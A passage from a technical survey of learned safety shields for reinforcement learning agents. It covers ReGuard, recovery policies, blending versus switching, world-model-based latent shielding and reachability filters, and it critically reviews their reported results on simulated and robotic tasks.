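Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Refusal to Recovery* that the usual safeguard for such agents is to block a dangerous output, which does not help when the agent is steering a car toward an obstacle. Their system, ReGuard, is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) that they trained in simulators to act as both critic and recovery policy. It learns a reachability value and recovers by taking the action with the highest value. Driving a simulated car that it perceived only through text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-5,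 a much larger model without this training and with its reasoning set to minimal, succeeded in 39.5 per cent and failed in 59.4 per cent. In a shopping task, the agent had to bring an overfull cart below 50 dollars before checkout. There were only eight starting carts, and ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven. In a third task, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, whenever the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, and from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent for a driver who heeded only urgent advice. The prompt in this task already contained the correct manoeuvre, so the task tested how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the manoeuvre itself.

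Pandya and colleagues showed the effect of late detection by combining parts of different shields. They had trained another recovery policy on labels from a controller that knew the car's true position. When this policy drove the car all the time, it succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs, compared with 85.2 per cent for the controller. They then used it as the fallback for a monitor that predicted only whether the next step would end in a crash. This combination brought hardly any more runs safely to the goal than a monitor that just stopped the car, because the recovery policy took over when a crash was already unavoidable.

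ReGuard has a related weakness. Its critic rejected only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy went on to fail. Like any reachability critic, it scores an action as if the best possible driving followed, so it approves actions that only a better recovery policy could survive. Whether a warning comes too late depends on the recovery policy that has to use it, so a critic trained for one policy can be wrong for another. Pandya and colleagues argue for training the critic and the recovery policy together, as ReGuard does, but the 56 per cent figure shows that joint training alone does not make them match.

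### When the two policies work against each other

A shield can also fail by keeping the agent from reaching its goal, even when no safety violation occurs. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot whose target lies straight behind an obstacle. The task policy drives toward the target until the critic's score crosses the threshold. The recovery policy then drives the robot back until the score drops and the task policy regains control, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. They call this the adversarial phenomenon, and they saw robots get stuck even after training had converged. If the robot is between the obstacle and the target, both policies move it in the same direction and the recovery policy speeds up the task.

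This shield resembles Recovery RL, but its critic and recovery policy are fully trained before task training begins. An agent first moves at random, and the critic learns how risky each action is if random behaviour follows. The recovery policy then trains with the negative of the critic's score as its reward. While the task policy learns, the usual switch gives control to the recovery policy whenever the critic scores a proposed action as too risky.

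To stop the two policies from fighting, Wang and colleagues add an extra term to the task policy's reward:

$$b = \alpha\, f\big(Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big)\, \langle a, a_{\text{rec}} \rangle$$

The function *f* rises from near 0 for safe actions to 1 or nearly 1 for risky ones, so the term matters only near hazards. The last factor is the dot product of the proposed action and the recovery action, which is positive if they point the same way, negative if they point in opposite directions and zero if they are at right angles. With α = 1, both actions of length 1 and *f* near 1, driving straight at the obstacle lowers the task policy's reward by about 1, backing away raises it by about 1, and going sideways doesn't change it. Going sideways is the way around the obstacle, so the task policy has an incentive to try it.

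A narrow theorem supports this. For a single step and an idealized *f* that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, it shows that the best action in a risky state becomes the recovery action as α grows without limit. But with a large α, a policy that plans ahead could in principle learn to enter a risky area repeatedly and back out again, because agreement earns a bonus only near hazards.

Wang and colleagues tested the shield in one environment, where a robot drives among pillars from a random start to a random target. They measured the ratio of average reward to average cost during training, where cost counts the time steps in unsafe states. The ratio was 1.32 for an unprotected agent and 2.56 with the shield but no extra reward. Adding the extra reward raised it only slightly, to about 2.67, with both versions of *f* they tried, a sigmoid curve and a Gaussian that levels off at the threshold.

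The differences were larger when they switched the recovery policy off and let each trained task policy drive alone, averaged over ten runs:

| Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Shield | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Shield and extra reward (sigmoid) | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Shield and extra reward (Gaussian) | 22.6 | 5.8 |

When the task policy ran without the switch, the extra reward cut its safety cost by a quarter to a half, for a small loss of task reward. The effect was smaller during training, probably because the switch was already preventing many of the violations. Even the best task policy, run without the switch, had more than a quarter of the safety cost of a policy trained with no shield. The extra reward could not replace the switch during training either. An agent with only the extra reward gradually became safer and did better than the unprotected agent, but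 it committed more violations than the agent with both.

In another of their comparisons, a critic that assumed random behaviour led to more reward and less cost than one that assumed the recovery policy would act next. The first critic's risk scores are too high, because the agent does not behave at random, but they trigger the recovery policy earlier. They also fell off evenly with distance from an obstacle, while the other critic's scores did not. If the recovery policy is imperfect, overestimating risk may work better than assuming that recovery will succeed.

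### Blending instead of switching

An abrupt switch can also disturb the learning itself. Cao and colleagues point out that once a fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on what the task policy proposed. Many different proposals then lead to the same outcome, and the learner gets little information about how to improve them. The behaviour of the system also changes suddenly at the threshold, which makes it hard for a network to predict the reward there. AutoSafe, their weighted average of the two actions, replaces the switch:

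$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}$$

Here *m* is the safety margin, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. The weight on the safe action is λ, and training adjusts the sharpness *p* between 1 and 25. At a margin of 0.1, the safe action has a weight of 0.85 if *p* is 1 but only 0.08 if *p* is 25, so with a high *p* the task policy keeps most of the control until the system is very close to the boundary. At the boundary, the safe action takes over completely, as in an ordinary switch. Blending also reduces exploration near hazards, because random noise in the proposed action is multiplied by 1 − λ.

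Cao and colleagues compared this with a plain switch that used the same fallback controller and the same safety margin, on four simulated tasks with five seeds each:

| Task | Return, switch | Return, blend | Violations, switch | Violations, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying a drone to a goal | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50.0 | 0 |
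| Walking on uneven ground | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Blending kept its large lead on the drone task at every takeover point except the most extreme one, where the fallback controls everything. The other results are less clear. The switch did slightly better at regulating glucose. On uneven ground, the difference is small compared with the variation between seeds, and with an earlier takeover the switch scored higher, 1,970 to 1,479, with no violations for either. Whether blending avoids violations also depends on the takeover point. When Cao and colleagues let the fallback take full control only at the outer edge of the safe region, the blended policy averaged one violation on the drone task and one on uneven ground.

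A further experiment reproduces something like the adversarial phenomenon under controlled conditions. The fallback always steers the cart to the centre of its track, while the task is to balance the pole either at the centre or 10 or 20 centimetres from it. With the switch, the agent at first needed fewer and fewer interventions. For the two off-centre targets, this decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, and the error in the agent's reward estimates rose sharply. With blending, the weight on the safe action kept falling in all three cases. Cao and colleagues also trained a physical cart-pole this way in three runs, and the agent improved while staying safe.

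In all of these experiments, the fallback and the safety margin come from a known model of the system, so they are better than those a learned shield could count on. Blending the task policy with a learned recovery policy can also combine two safe actions into an unsafe one. For example, if the task policy would pass a pillar on the left and the recovery policy would pass it on the right, an equal mixture of the two would steer the robot into the pillar. AutoSafe's derivation rules this out by assuming that the safety margin changes roughly linearly between the two actions, which is plausible for a pole on a cart but false for a robot in front of a pillar. AutoSafe's full takeover at the boundary would still save the robot if the fallback were certain to work from there, but a learned recovery policy does not provide that certainty.

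## Shields computed in a learned world model

The model-based recovery policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues simulates the future only after the safety critic has rejected an action. A shield can also use simulation to decide whether to reject the action. It runs the simulation in a world model learned from the agent's own experience, so it also suits agents that receive only camera images.

### From images to latent states

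He and colleagues tested such a shield on a grid that the agent sees as a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. Each image consists of 12,288 numbers, most of which are irrelevant to safety. Their world model, which they adapted from an agent called Dreamer, compresses the current image and the memory of earlier ones into a latent state of 230 numbers. It then predicts how that state will change.

The latent state at time *t* has a part $d_t$ that carries the memory and a part $z_t$ that adds information from the current image $o_t$. Three networks do the work:

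$$d_t = f(d_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid d_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid d_t)$$

The first network updates the memory using the previous latent state and action. The second computes $z_t$ from the memory and the new image, and the third predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone. The last two output probability distributions, which the program samples, so the model can represent chance events such as a fall that happens one time in five.

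Training pulls the third network's distribution toward the second's. Once the two distributions are close, the model can run without images. The program uses $\hat{z}_t$ in place of $z_t$, supplies an action, computes the next state and repeats this for any number of steps. But each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate as the simulation gets longer.

He and colleagues add a classifier that labels each latent state safe or unsafe. They train it on real episodes, in which the environment signals after every step whether a violation has occurred. Dreamer also trains the task policy inside the world model, in simulated runs of 15 steps. Violations in these runs do no damage, but the classifier must still be trained on real violations.

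### Counting unsafe futures

The shield of He and colleagues, which they call latent shielding, checks a proposed action as follows:

1. Apply the action to the current latent state in the world model.
2. Let the task policy choose the later actions, with some random noise added, until the simulation is *H* steps long.
3. Count the future as unsafe if the classifier labels any of its states unsafe.
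4. Repeat this *N* times and intervene if the share of unsafe futures exceeds the risk threshold ε.

When the shield intervenes, it runs the same check on other actions until one passes. If none does, the agent takes a random action. Engineers can later turn the simulated futures back into images to see which violation the model predicted. They can't do this with a safety critic, which outputs only a single score.

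Suppose the robot at the ledge proposes the shortcut, *N* is 20 and ε is 0.15. The shield then intervenes if four or more futures end in a fall. With a perfect model, each future ends in a fall with probability 0.2, so on average four do. But the number varies between checks, and in 41 per cent of them it is three or fewer, so the shield allows the shortcut even though its true risk is above the threshold.

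Step 2 simulates futures under the task policy without the shield, so a robot approaching the ledge gets a risk estimate of about 0.2, even though the shield could still send it on the detour.

### When to switch the shield on

At the start of training, the world model's predictions are useless. If the untrained classifier labels every state unsafe, the shield, like an overly pessimistic safety critic, prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct the classifier.

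He and colleagues therefore begin without the shield and introduce it once the model's errors stop falling quickly. On the grid, they left it off for the first 10 episodes, then used it in every third episode, every second episode after episode 20, and every episode after episode 30. They also lowered the risk threshold from 0.5 to 0.125 during training. In the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents whose shield was on from the start. He and colleagues report only reward for this comparison, so it does not show how many extra violations the unshielded episodes caused.

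### What the shield achieved on the grid

The agent had to reach targets while avoiding red squares. He and colleagues trained five agents of each kind and compared latent shielding with no shield and with bounded prescience shielding, an earlier method that searches the possible futures in the true simulator:

| Maps | Measure | Latent shield | No shield | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Test reward | 15,067 | 13,148 | 12,468 |
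| Fixed | Test violations per episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Fixed | Training violations | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 |
| Procedurally generated | Test reward | 8,084 | 6,825 | 1,938 |
| Procedurally generated | Test violations per episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 |
| Procedurally generated | Training violations | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 |

On both kinds of map, the agent with the latent shield committed about one seventh as many test violations as the agent without a shield. On the generated maps, it still committed one roughly every 110 steps in episodes of 500 steps. The agent whose shield used the true simulator committed none, which suggests that the remaining violations come from the learned model or from sampling too few futures, since the grid can be crossed safely.

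Training violations fell by 45 per cent on the fixed maps but by only 8 per cent on the generated ones, and the 8 per cent drop was smaller than the variation between agents. He and colleagues do not explain why the shield helped less on generated maps. Perhaps the model needs longer to learn when the maps keep changing, and the shield acts on poor predictions for much of that time. The shielded agents on generated maps were much safer in testing, but they committed almost as many violations during training as agents without a shield.

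He and colleagues do not say outright that the shield was on during these tests, but they describe it as part of deployment, so the test figures most likely measure the shielded policy. In that case, the figures do not measure how safe the task policy is without the shield. They also do not isolate the shield's effect, because He and colleagues also trained the task policy to avoid hazards by replacing the reward with a penalty at every violation and every intervention.

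The grid is an easy test of lookahead because the agent can stop or turn at any moment, and a horizon of two steps was enough. In a second task, a car had to drive quickly to the edge of a cliff without going over. It had to brake several steps ahead, so the horizon was six. At each step the controls could stick and repeat the last action. When they stuck half the time, the car with the latent shield went over the edge 0.18 times per test episode, compared with 0.54 without a shield and 0.22 with a shield that used the true simulator. These differences are small relative to the variation in the results. When the controls stuck one time in ten, none of the three agents went over in testing, and the one with the latent shield earned less reward than the one without a shield (8.57 compared with 10.76).

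### Looking further ahead with a critic

A violation can become unavoidable long before it happens. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, give the example of a robot next to a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. If the shield checks only two squares ahead, it lets the robot step onto the belt because the vat is out of range. By the time the shield predicts the fall, the robot cannot escape.

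Simulating more steps would help only if the model stayed accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore stop after *H* = 15 steps and let a safety critic estimate what follows. They replace the safe-or-unsafe label with a predicted cost, which is *C* for a violation and 0 otherwise. Each simulated future then receives a total:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1}\,\hat{c}_t + \min\{v_1(x_H),\, v_2(x_H)\}$$

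Here $\hat{c}_t$ is the predicted cost at step *t*, $x_H$ is the last simulated latent state, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two critics that estimate the later cost if the task policy stays in control. Using the lower estimate makes the shield less cautious. Thananjeyan and colleagues, who were more concerned about missed hazards, used the higher estimate.

A future counts as safe if its cost is below $\gamma^{T-1} C$, where *T* is the longer horizon that the shield is meant to cover, here 30 steps. A violation at step *t* adds $\gamma^{t-1} C$ to the cost, so any violation in the first *T* steps would bring the total to at least that limit.

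That reasoning works for the conveyor belt, where the fall is certain, but not for a gamble, because a critic returns an average. In the Atari experiments γ was 0.999, so the limit was about 0.97*C*. Suppose a simulated future ends at the ledge, with the task policy about to take the shortcut. The correct critic value is 0.2*C*, far below the limit, so the shield counts this and every other future that ends there as safe. If the simulation had continued across the ledge, a fifth of the futures would have ended in a fall. The shield therefore responds to a violation beyond step 15 only if it is nearly certain, not merely likely.

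Goodall and Belardinelli also change the fallback to a recovery policy that they train inside the world model to minimize predicted cost. Another change is that they use no penalty for interventions and no schedule for introducing the shield.

### How many futures are enough

The ledge example showed that 20 futures give a noisy estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many the shield needs. If it could sample from the true environment, its estimate of the probability of staying safe would be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of futures *m* satisfies

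$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

(In this formula ε is the estimation error, not the risk threshold.) With a learned model, part of the permitted error has to cover the model's mistakes, and the requirement becomes four times as large:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.1, the first formula gives 185 futures and the second 740. The experiments used 512, for which the second formula gives δ ≈ 0.25. That figure covers errors in both directions, but only overestimating safety is dangerous, and the limit for that error alone is about 0.13.

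The designers also chose a tolerated risk Δ of 0.1. To allow for the estimation error, the shield approves an action only if the share of safe futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε = 0.99, so at most five of the 512 futures may be unsafe. This reduces the nominal tolerance of 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

More samples cannot correct a wrong model, so the bound assumes the model is sufficiently accurate. In every state, the total variation distance between the learned and true distributions of the next state must be at most ε/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps ahead. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. With ε = 0.09 and *n* = 30, the limit is 0.003. If the robot falls from the ledge with probability 0.2, the model must assign that event a probability between 0.197 and 0.203.

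Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety. They also calculate how much data would ensure it in a small environment where the model counts what happened after each action. On a grid with four actions and four possible next squares, with δ = 0.1, their formula requires about 10 million tries of each action in each state, while their agents took 10 million steps in an entire Atari training run.

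For images, they show that a model that predicts the next latent state well also predicts the underlying state well, as long as the latent state retains all relevant past information. Dreamer's training reduces the latent prediction error, but nothing ensures that the error gets as low as 0.003. The bound also applies to futures simulated to the end, while the Atari shield stops simulating halfway and relies on a critic. The bound is a useful guide to how many futures to sample, but it does not certify the shields in the experiments.

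### Results on Atari games

The first Atari experiments compared an agent with and without the shield on two games. In Assault, where the player must avoid lasers and keep a gun from overheating, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 with the shield. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to avoid being hit and manage its oxygen, they fell from 15,697 to 4,889. The best score rose in Assault and fell in Seaquest.

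The later work covers five games and a newer version of Dreamer. It also includes an agent with no shield that receives a penalty for violations, the size of which adapts during training:

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty only | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
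| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shielded agent had the fewest violations of the three in every game, but the reduction ranged from 21 per cent in Enduro to 97 per cent in Kung-Fu Master. In Enduro, a racing game where a violation is a crash, two standard agents with neither a world model nor a shield crashed less often than the shielded one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

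The scores are high because staying safe mostly helps the player win in these games, as Goodall and Belardinelli note. Even the best result had 10,936 violations in 10 million steps, far too many for a physical robot. Goodall and Belardinelli also acknowledge that the shield can guarantee little early in training, because all its parts start untrained.

### Results in continuous control

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the method to Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots steer past hazards to a goal. The quickest route often leads through a hazard, so safety and reward conflict. The original shield performed poorly on these tasks, and its returns varied widely. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the task policy and the shield "fight for control", similar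 to the adversarial phenomenon that Wang and colleagues described.

To remedy this, they give the task policy some information about safety during training, which the first Atari version had avoided. They tried three methods. The simplest subtracts a multiple of the expected cost from the return. The second also reduces the influence of simulated futures that contain a violation, so that the task policy does not learn from reward collected on an unsafe route. The third scales the return according to how an action changes the recovery policy's chance of staying safe.

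The table compares the shield and the simplest penalty with an agent that had an adaptive penalty and no shield. Each figure is an average over five runs:

| Task | Return, shield | Return, no shield | Violations, shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 17.3 | 19.2 | 9,354 | 24,996 |
| Point robot, harder course | 10.6 | 15.8 | 29,720 | 52,157 |
| Car | 8.9 | 11.2 | 11,423 | 28,639 |

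The shield cut violations by 43 to 63 per cent, but the agents learned more slowly with it. Both agents received a penalty, so the shield probably accounts for much of the difference, although the two penalties were not identical.

On the easier course, Goodall and Belardinelli also trained the agents for ten times as long. The returns of the two more elaborate methods came close to the unshielded agent's, while the simplest penalty became unstable. The three shielded agents averaged about 11,400 violations in the shorter runs and 18,100 in the longer ones. Most of the violations therefore came in the first tenth of training, when the world model, the critics and the recovery policy had seen the least data.

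### A reachability critic trained in imagination

Sampled lookahead has to simulate the policy it protects. The simulated futures change whenever that policy changes, and if a person is steering the robot, the shield has no policy to simulate. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) avoid this by training a reachability critic inside the world model. The critic scores a state by the best outcome any policy could achieve from there, so one filter can serve any task policy or a human operator.

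Nobody can easily write down a safety margin for spilling the contents of a bag, but people can tell from an image whether something has spilled. Nakamura and colleagues therefore learn the margin from labelled images. Their classifier ℓ takes a latent state *x* and outputs a number, and training pushes the number above a small positive value for safe images and below the corresponding negative value for failures. The critic then learns from

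$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\{\ell(x),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(x')]\}$$

where *x'* is the next latent state that the world model predicts. This is the discounted reachability equation with ℓ in place of the measured margin and the world model in place of the true dynamics. For the car experiment described below, each simulated run starts from an encoded real image and lasts 25 steps, so that it does not drift too far from the data. A second output of the training is a recovery policy that seeks the highest value. None of this requires further contact with the real environment.

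The equation averages over the model's possible next states, which can hide a serious risk. Suppose the ledge had no detour, and ℓ were 1 for safe states and −1 after a fall. Without the discount, the value of standing at the ledge would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the critic would classify it as safe even though the only way forward ends in a fall one time in five. As a remedy, Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled next states instead of the average.

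### Checking the critic against an exact solution

Such a critic is hard to check on a robot, because nobody knows the correct values. Nakamura and colleagues therefore began with a simulated car simple enough to solve exactly. It drives at 1 metre per second, can turn left or right at a fixed rate or go straight, and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. If it is heading for the centre, it must start turning about half a metre from the obstacle's surface. For the last ten steps or so before the car hits the obstacle, the images still show a clear gap, but no steering can prevent the collision.

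The world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering, using images and the car's heading. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues trained a second critic by the same method but gave it the car's exact position and the true dynamics. They then compared both with the exact solution:

| | Critic using images | Critic using the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states correctly classified | 75.9% | 77.1% |
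| Unsafe states correctly classified | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Unsafe states classified as safe | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Collisions avoided, from 250 starts | 240 | 246 |

The percentages are shares of all states. The critic using images made slightly more errors overall, but more of them were overly cautious. An exact controller could have avoided a collision from all 250 starts, so the ten failures come from the learned recovery policy. The good results are unsurprising, because random driving covers nearly everything a car can do in such a small space.

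When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the training data, the critic classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. The shield was too cautious because the model lacked this escape route. If the data had left out a danger instead, the shield would not have been cautious enough.

### Blocks and sweets

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one unsafe sequence of 28 steps, the classifier flagged the failure only at the end, when the blocks had fallen. The critic's value had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

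Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with one that used the probability critic of Srinivasan and colleagues. Both had the same world model and failure classifier, and each had its own recovery policy. Over 50 starts, the results were:

| Filter | Success | Red block knocked over | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Probability critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
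| Probability critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability critic | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The probability critic was very sensitive to its threshold. The reachability critic did better on every measure, but one run in five still failed, and the gap between 20 and 28 per cent is four runs. Its threshold also needed tuning. In theory the filter should intervene when the value falls to 0, but Nakamura and colleagues set the limit at 0.4 to leave room for errors.

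In the third experiment, a physical robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs with random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which it spilled Skittles. When a person steering the arm grabbed the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement. It slowed a sideways movement of the bag and did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by the open end.

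A task policy trained on deliberately bad examples spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those 4 runs spilled only a single sweet. A well-trained task policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

The same filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder, pretrained on a large collection of other images, recognized the bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model had never learned how stiffer bags move and so mispredicted what would happen to them.

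### Training the filter on simulated failures

Latent shielding left the agent unprotected until its world model was good enough. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead begins by training a model on recorded data, then trains the filter in that model until the filter passes a test there. The task policy acts in the real environment only after that, with the filter on. The new data improve the model, and the cycle repeats. "Dyna" is an older name for reinforcement learning that mixes real experience with simulated experience from a learned model.

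The model predicts ordinary state vectors, such as positions and speeds, rather than latent states from images. The filter treats regions where the model is uncertain as failures, which confines the agent to a familiar region that grows with each cycle.

In each state, the filter's policy outputs a boundary that divides the possible actions into permitted and forbidden ones. The agent then executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one, rather than handing control to a separate fallback. For a cart that accepts forces between −1 and 1, the boundary might permit only forces of 0.5 or more. A proposed force of −0.2 then becomes 0.5, while 0.7 passes unchanged. The policy receives a reward of 1 for every step without a failure and a large penalty for a failure. A smaller penalty for restrictive boundaries keeps it from forbidding more than necessary.

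Because simulated runs can start from any state, Eisele and colleagues can concentrate on difficult cases. Some runs start where real episodes start. Others start from states in earlier simulated runs that either ended in failure, where the filter evidently needs more training, or earned high task reward, where needless restrictions would reduce reward the most. The proposed actions come partly from the latest task policy with noise added and partly from noise alone, so the filter also learns to correct actions that the task policy would rarely propose.

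They tested the method with ten seeds on two simulated tasks: moving a cart with a balanced pole to a goal near its physical limits, and walking on two legs. On both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of three comparison methods, and no cart run had more than one failure. Starting simulated runs only from ordinary starting states increased failures on the cart. Removing the penalty for restrictive boundaries left the filter safe but lowered task performance.

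The count excludes any failures in the initial data. To keep the comparison fair, the two methods that could not use recorded data got the same number of practice steps before counting began. The filter also hurt performance on the walking task, where the agent did about as well as an established safe method but worse than an agent trained with a similar model and no protection. The filtered agent's progress stalled, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expanding the familiar region when the state has 17 dimensions.

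## Protection in unfamiliar states

The filter of Eisele and colleagues keeps its agent within the region that the training data cover. Most learned shields have to work in whatever states the task policy visits, and the policy eventually reaches one unlike any in the data. This can happen in four ways, which affect different parts of the shield.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar state

A new layout of familiar hazards is the mildest case. Suppose the ledge robot moves to another building, where the ledges look the same and are just as dangerous but are in different places. If the safety critic has learned where falls happen rather than what a ledge looks like, it misses the new ledges and triggers needless interventions where the old ones used to be. Varied training data seem to help. On the grid of He and colleagues, the shield cut test violations by the same factor on generated maps as on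 fixed ones.

A state can also lie far from the training data even when the environment has not changed. The robot might trip and end up hanging half over the edge, a position absent from its records. Here the world model fails, or the critic if the shield has no world model. A neural network returns a number for any input, but without data on similar states that number may be wrong. The shield misses dangers that the data left out. It also intervenes needlessly where the data left out an escape route, as in the right-turn experiment of Nakamura and colleagues.

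When the dynamics change, the robot's actions have new effects even in familiar places. Frost might raise the chance of falling on the shortcut from 0.2 to 0.5. The world model and the critic would then be out of date and underestimate the risk. They can also overestimate it. If better tyres reduce the chance of falling to 0.01, the critic still scores the shortcut at 0.2 and the shield blocks it unnecessarily.

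A new task policy can make the critic unreliable even if the building and the physics stay the same. The policy may visit states far from the critic's training data. The critic can also be wrong in familiar states, because the correct scores of many critics depend on which policy acts next. A critic trained with a cautious task policy misses hazards under a bolder one, and a critic trained with a bold policy triggers needless interventions under a cautious one. Reachability critics avoid this mismatch, but they can also lack data on the states a new policy visits.

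### A filter that did worse than none

A learned filter can do more harm than good. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that moves objects by disturbing the water around them. In the transporting task, the robot squirts water at a cube to push it into a target area. In the gathering task, it paddles with a spatula to bring two objects close together. Small changes in the robot's motion can cause large changes in the flow, most of which the robot cannot observe.

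Their filter has two learned parts. A neural operator, a network that maps one function of time to another, predicts the objects' motion from the whole sequence of the robot's commands. A second network scores positions and times against the safety requirement. At each step, the filter adds the proposed command to those already executed, predicts the motion, and combines the prediction with the objects' observed positions. It then looks for the smallest change to the command that satisfies a condition on the score. If that change exceeds a set limit, the filter executes the proposed command unchanged, because the correction may come from an error in the model. This rule limits the damage from bad corrections, but it also means the filter doesn't intervene when a real danger requires a large correction.

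Li and colleagues call this an online filter. They compared it with an offline filter, which applies a previously trained neural operator as a fixed filter. The table shows the share of safe runs:

| | Transporting | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Offline filter | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Online filter | 80.2% | 63.6% |

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the filter's need to adapt online to the current task policy and the dynamics of the environment. However, their online filter's networks stay fixed while it runs, and it adapts only by solving its problem again at every step from the latest observation. That may be enough, because once a filter has changed a few commands, the objects leave the paths on which it was trained, and only a filter that keeps observing them can correct its predictions.

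"Safe" also has an unusual meaning here, since the objects must reach the target and stay there until the end of the run. The offline filter may therefore have only kept the robot from finishing, without steering anything into danger, which is closer to needless intervention than to a missed hazard. In the transporting task, runs spent an average of 196 of their 200 steps outside the requirement with the offline filter and 179 with no filter. The sample may also be small, because the gathering percentages match 5, 3 and 7 safe runs out of 11.

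The task policy and the physics were the same in training and testing, so this experiment does not test transfer to a new environment. The only new policy was the shielded one. The filter learned from runs of the unfiltered policy and then had to predict runs altered by its own corrections.

### Counting disagreement as danger

If a world model is unreliable in unfamiliar states, the shield can try to keep the robot out of them. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, add this idea to the latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues and call the result UNISafe. They illustrate the problem with a simulated car whose world model has no data on one of two hazards. When the model simulates the car driving into that hazard, the next predicted image shows the car in a safe place elsewhere. A critic trained on such simulations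 learns to treat driving into the hazard as harmless.

UNISafe trains an ensemble, a group of networks that all predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each starts from different random weights. Where data are plentiful, the networks learn the same answer, and where data are missing, their answers tend to differ. Each network outputs a probability distribution. Seo and colleagues measure the disagreement *u* among *K* networks as

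$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of network *k* and *H*, an entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and *u* is 0. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, *u* is large. The subtraction matters because a chance event that the model knows well, such as a fall one time in five, should not count as unfamiliar.

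A latent state *x* now counts as a failure if the classifier ℓ labels it unsafe or if the disagreement exceeds a limit $u_{\max}$:

$$\tilde{\ell}(x,u) = \min\{\ell(x),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\}$$

The constant κ puts the two terms on a comparable scale. The reachability critic and the recovery policy train as before with this new margin. The critic gives a negative value to states from which the robot will end up in either a known failure or unfamiliar territory whatever it does, and the recovery policy learns to steer the robot back to states that the model can predict.

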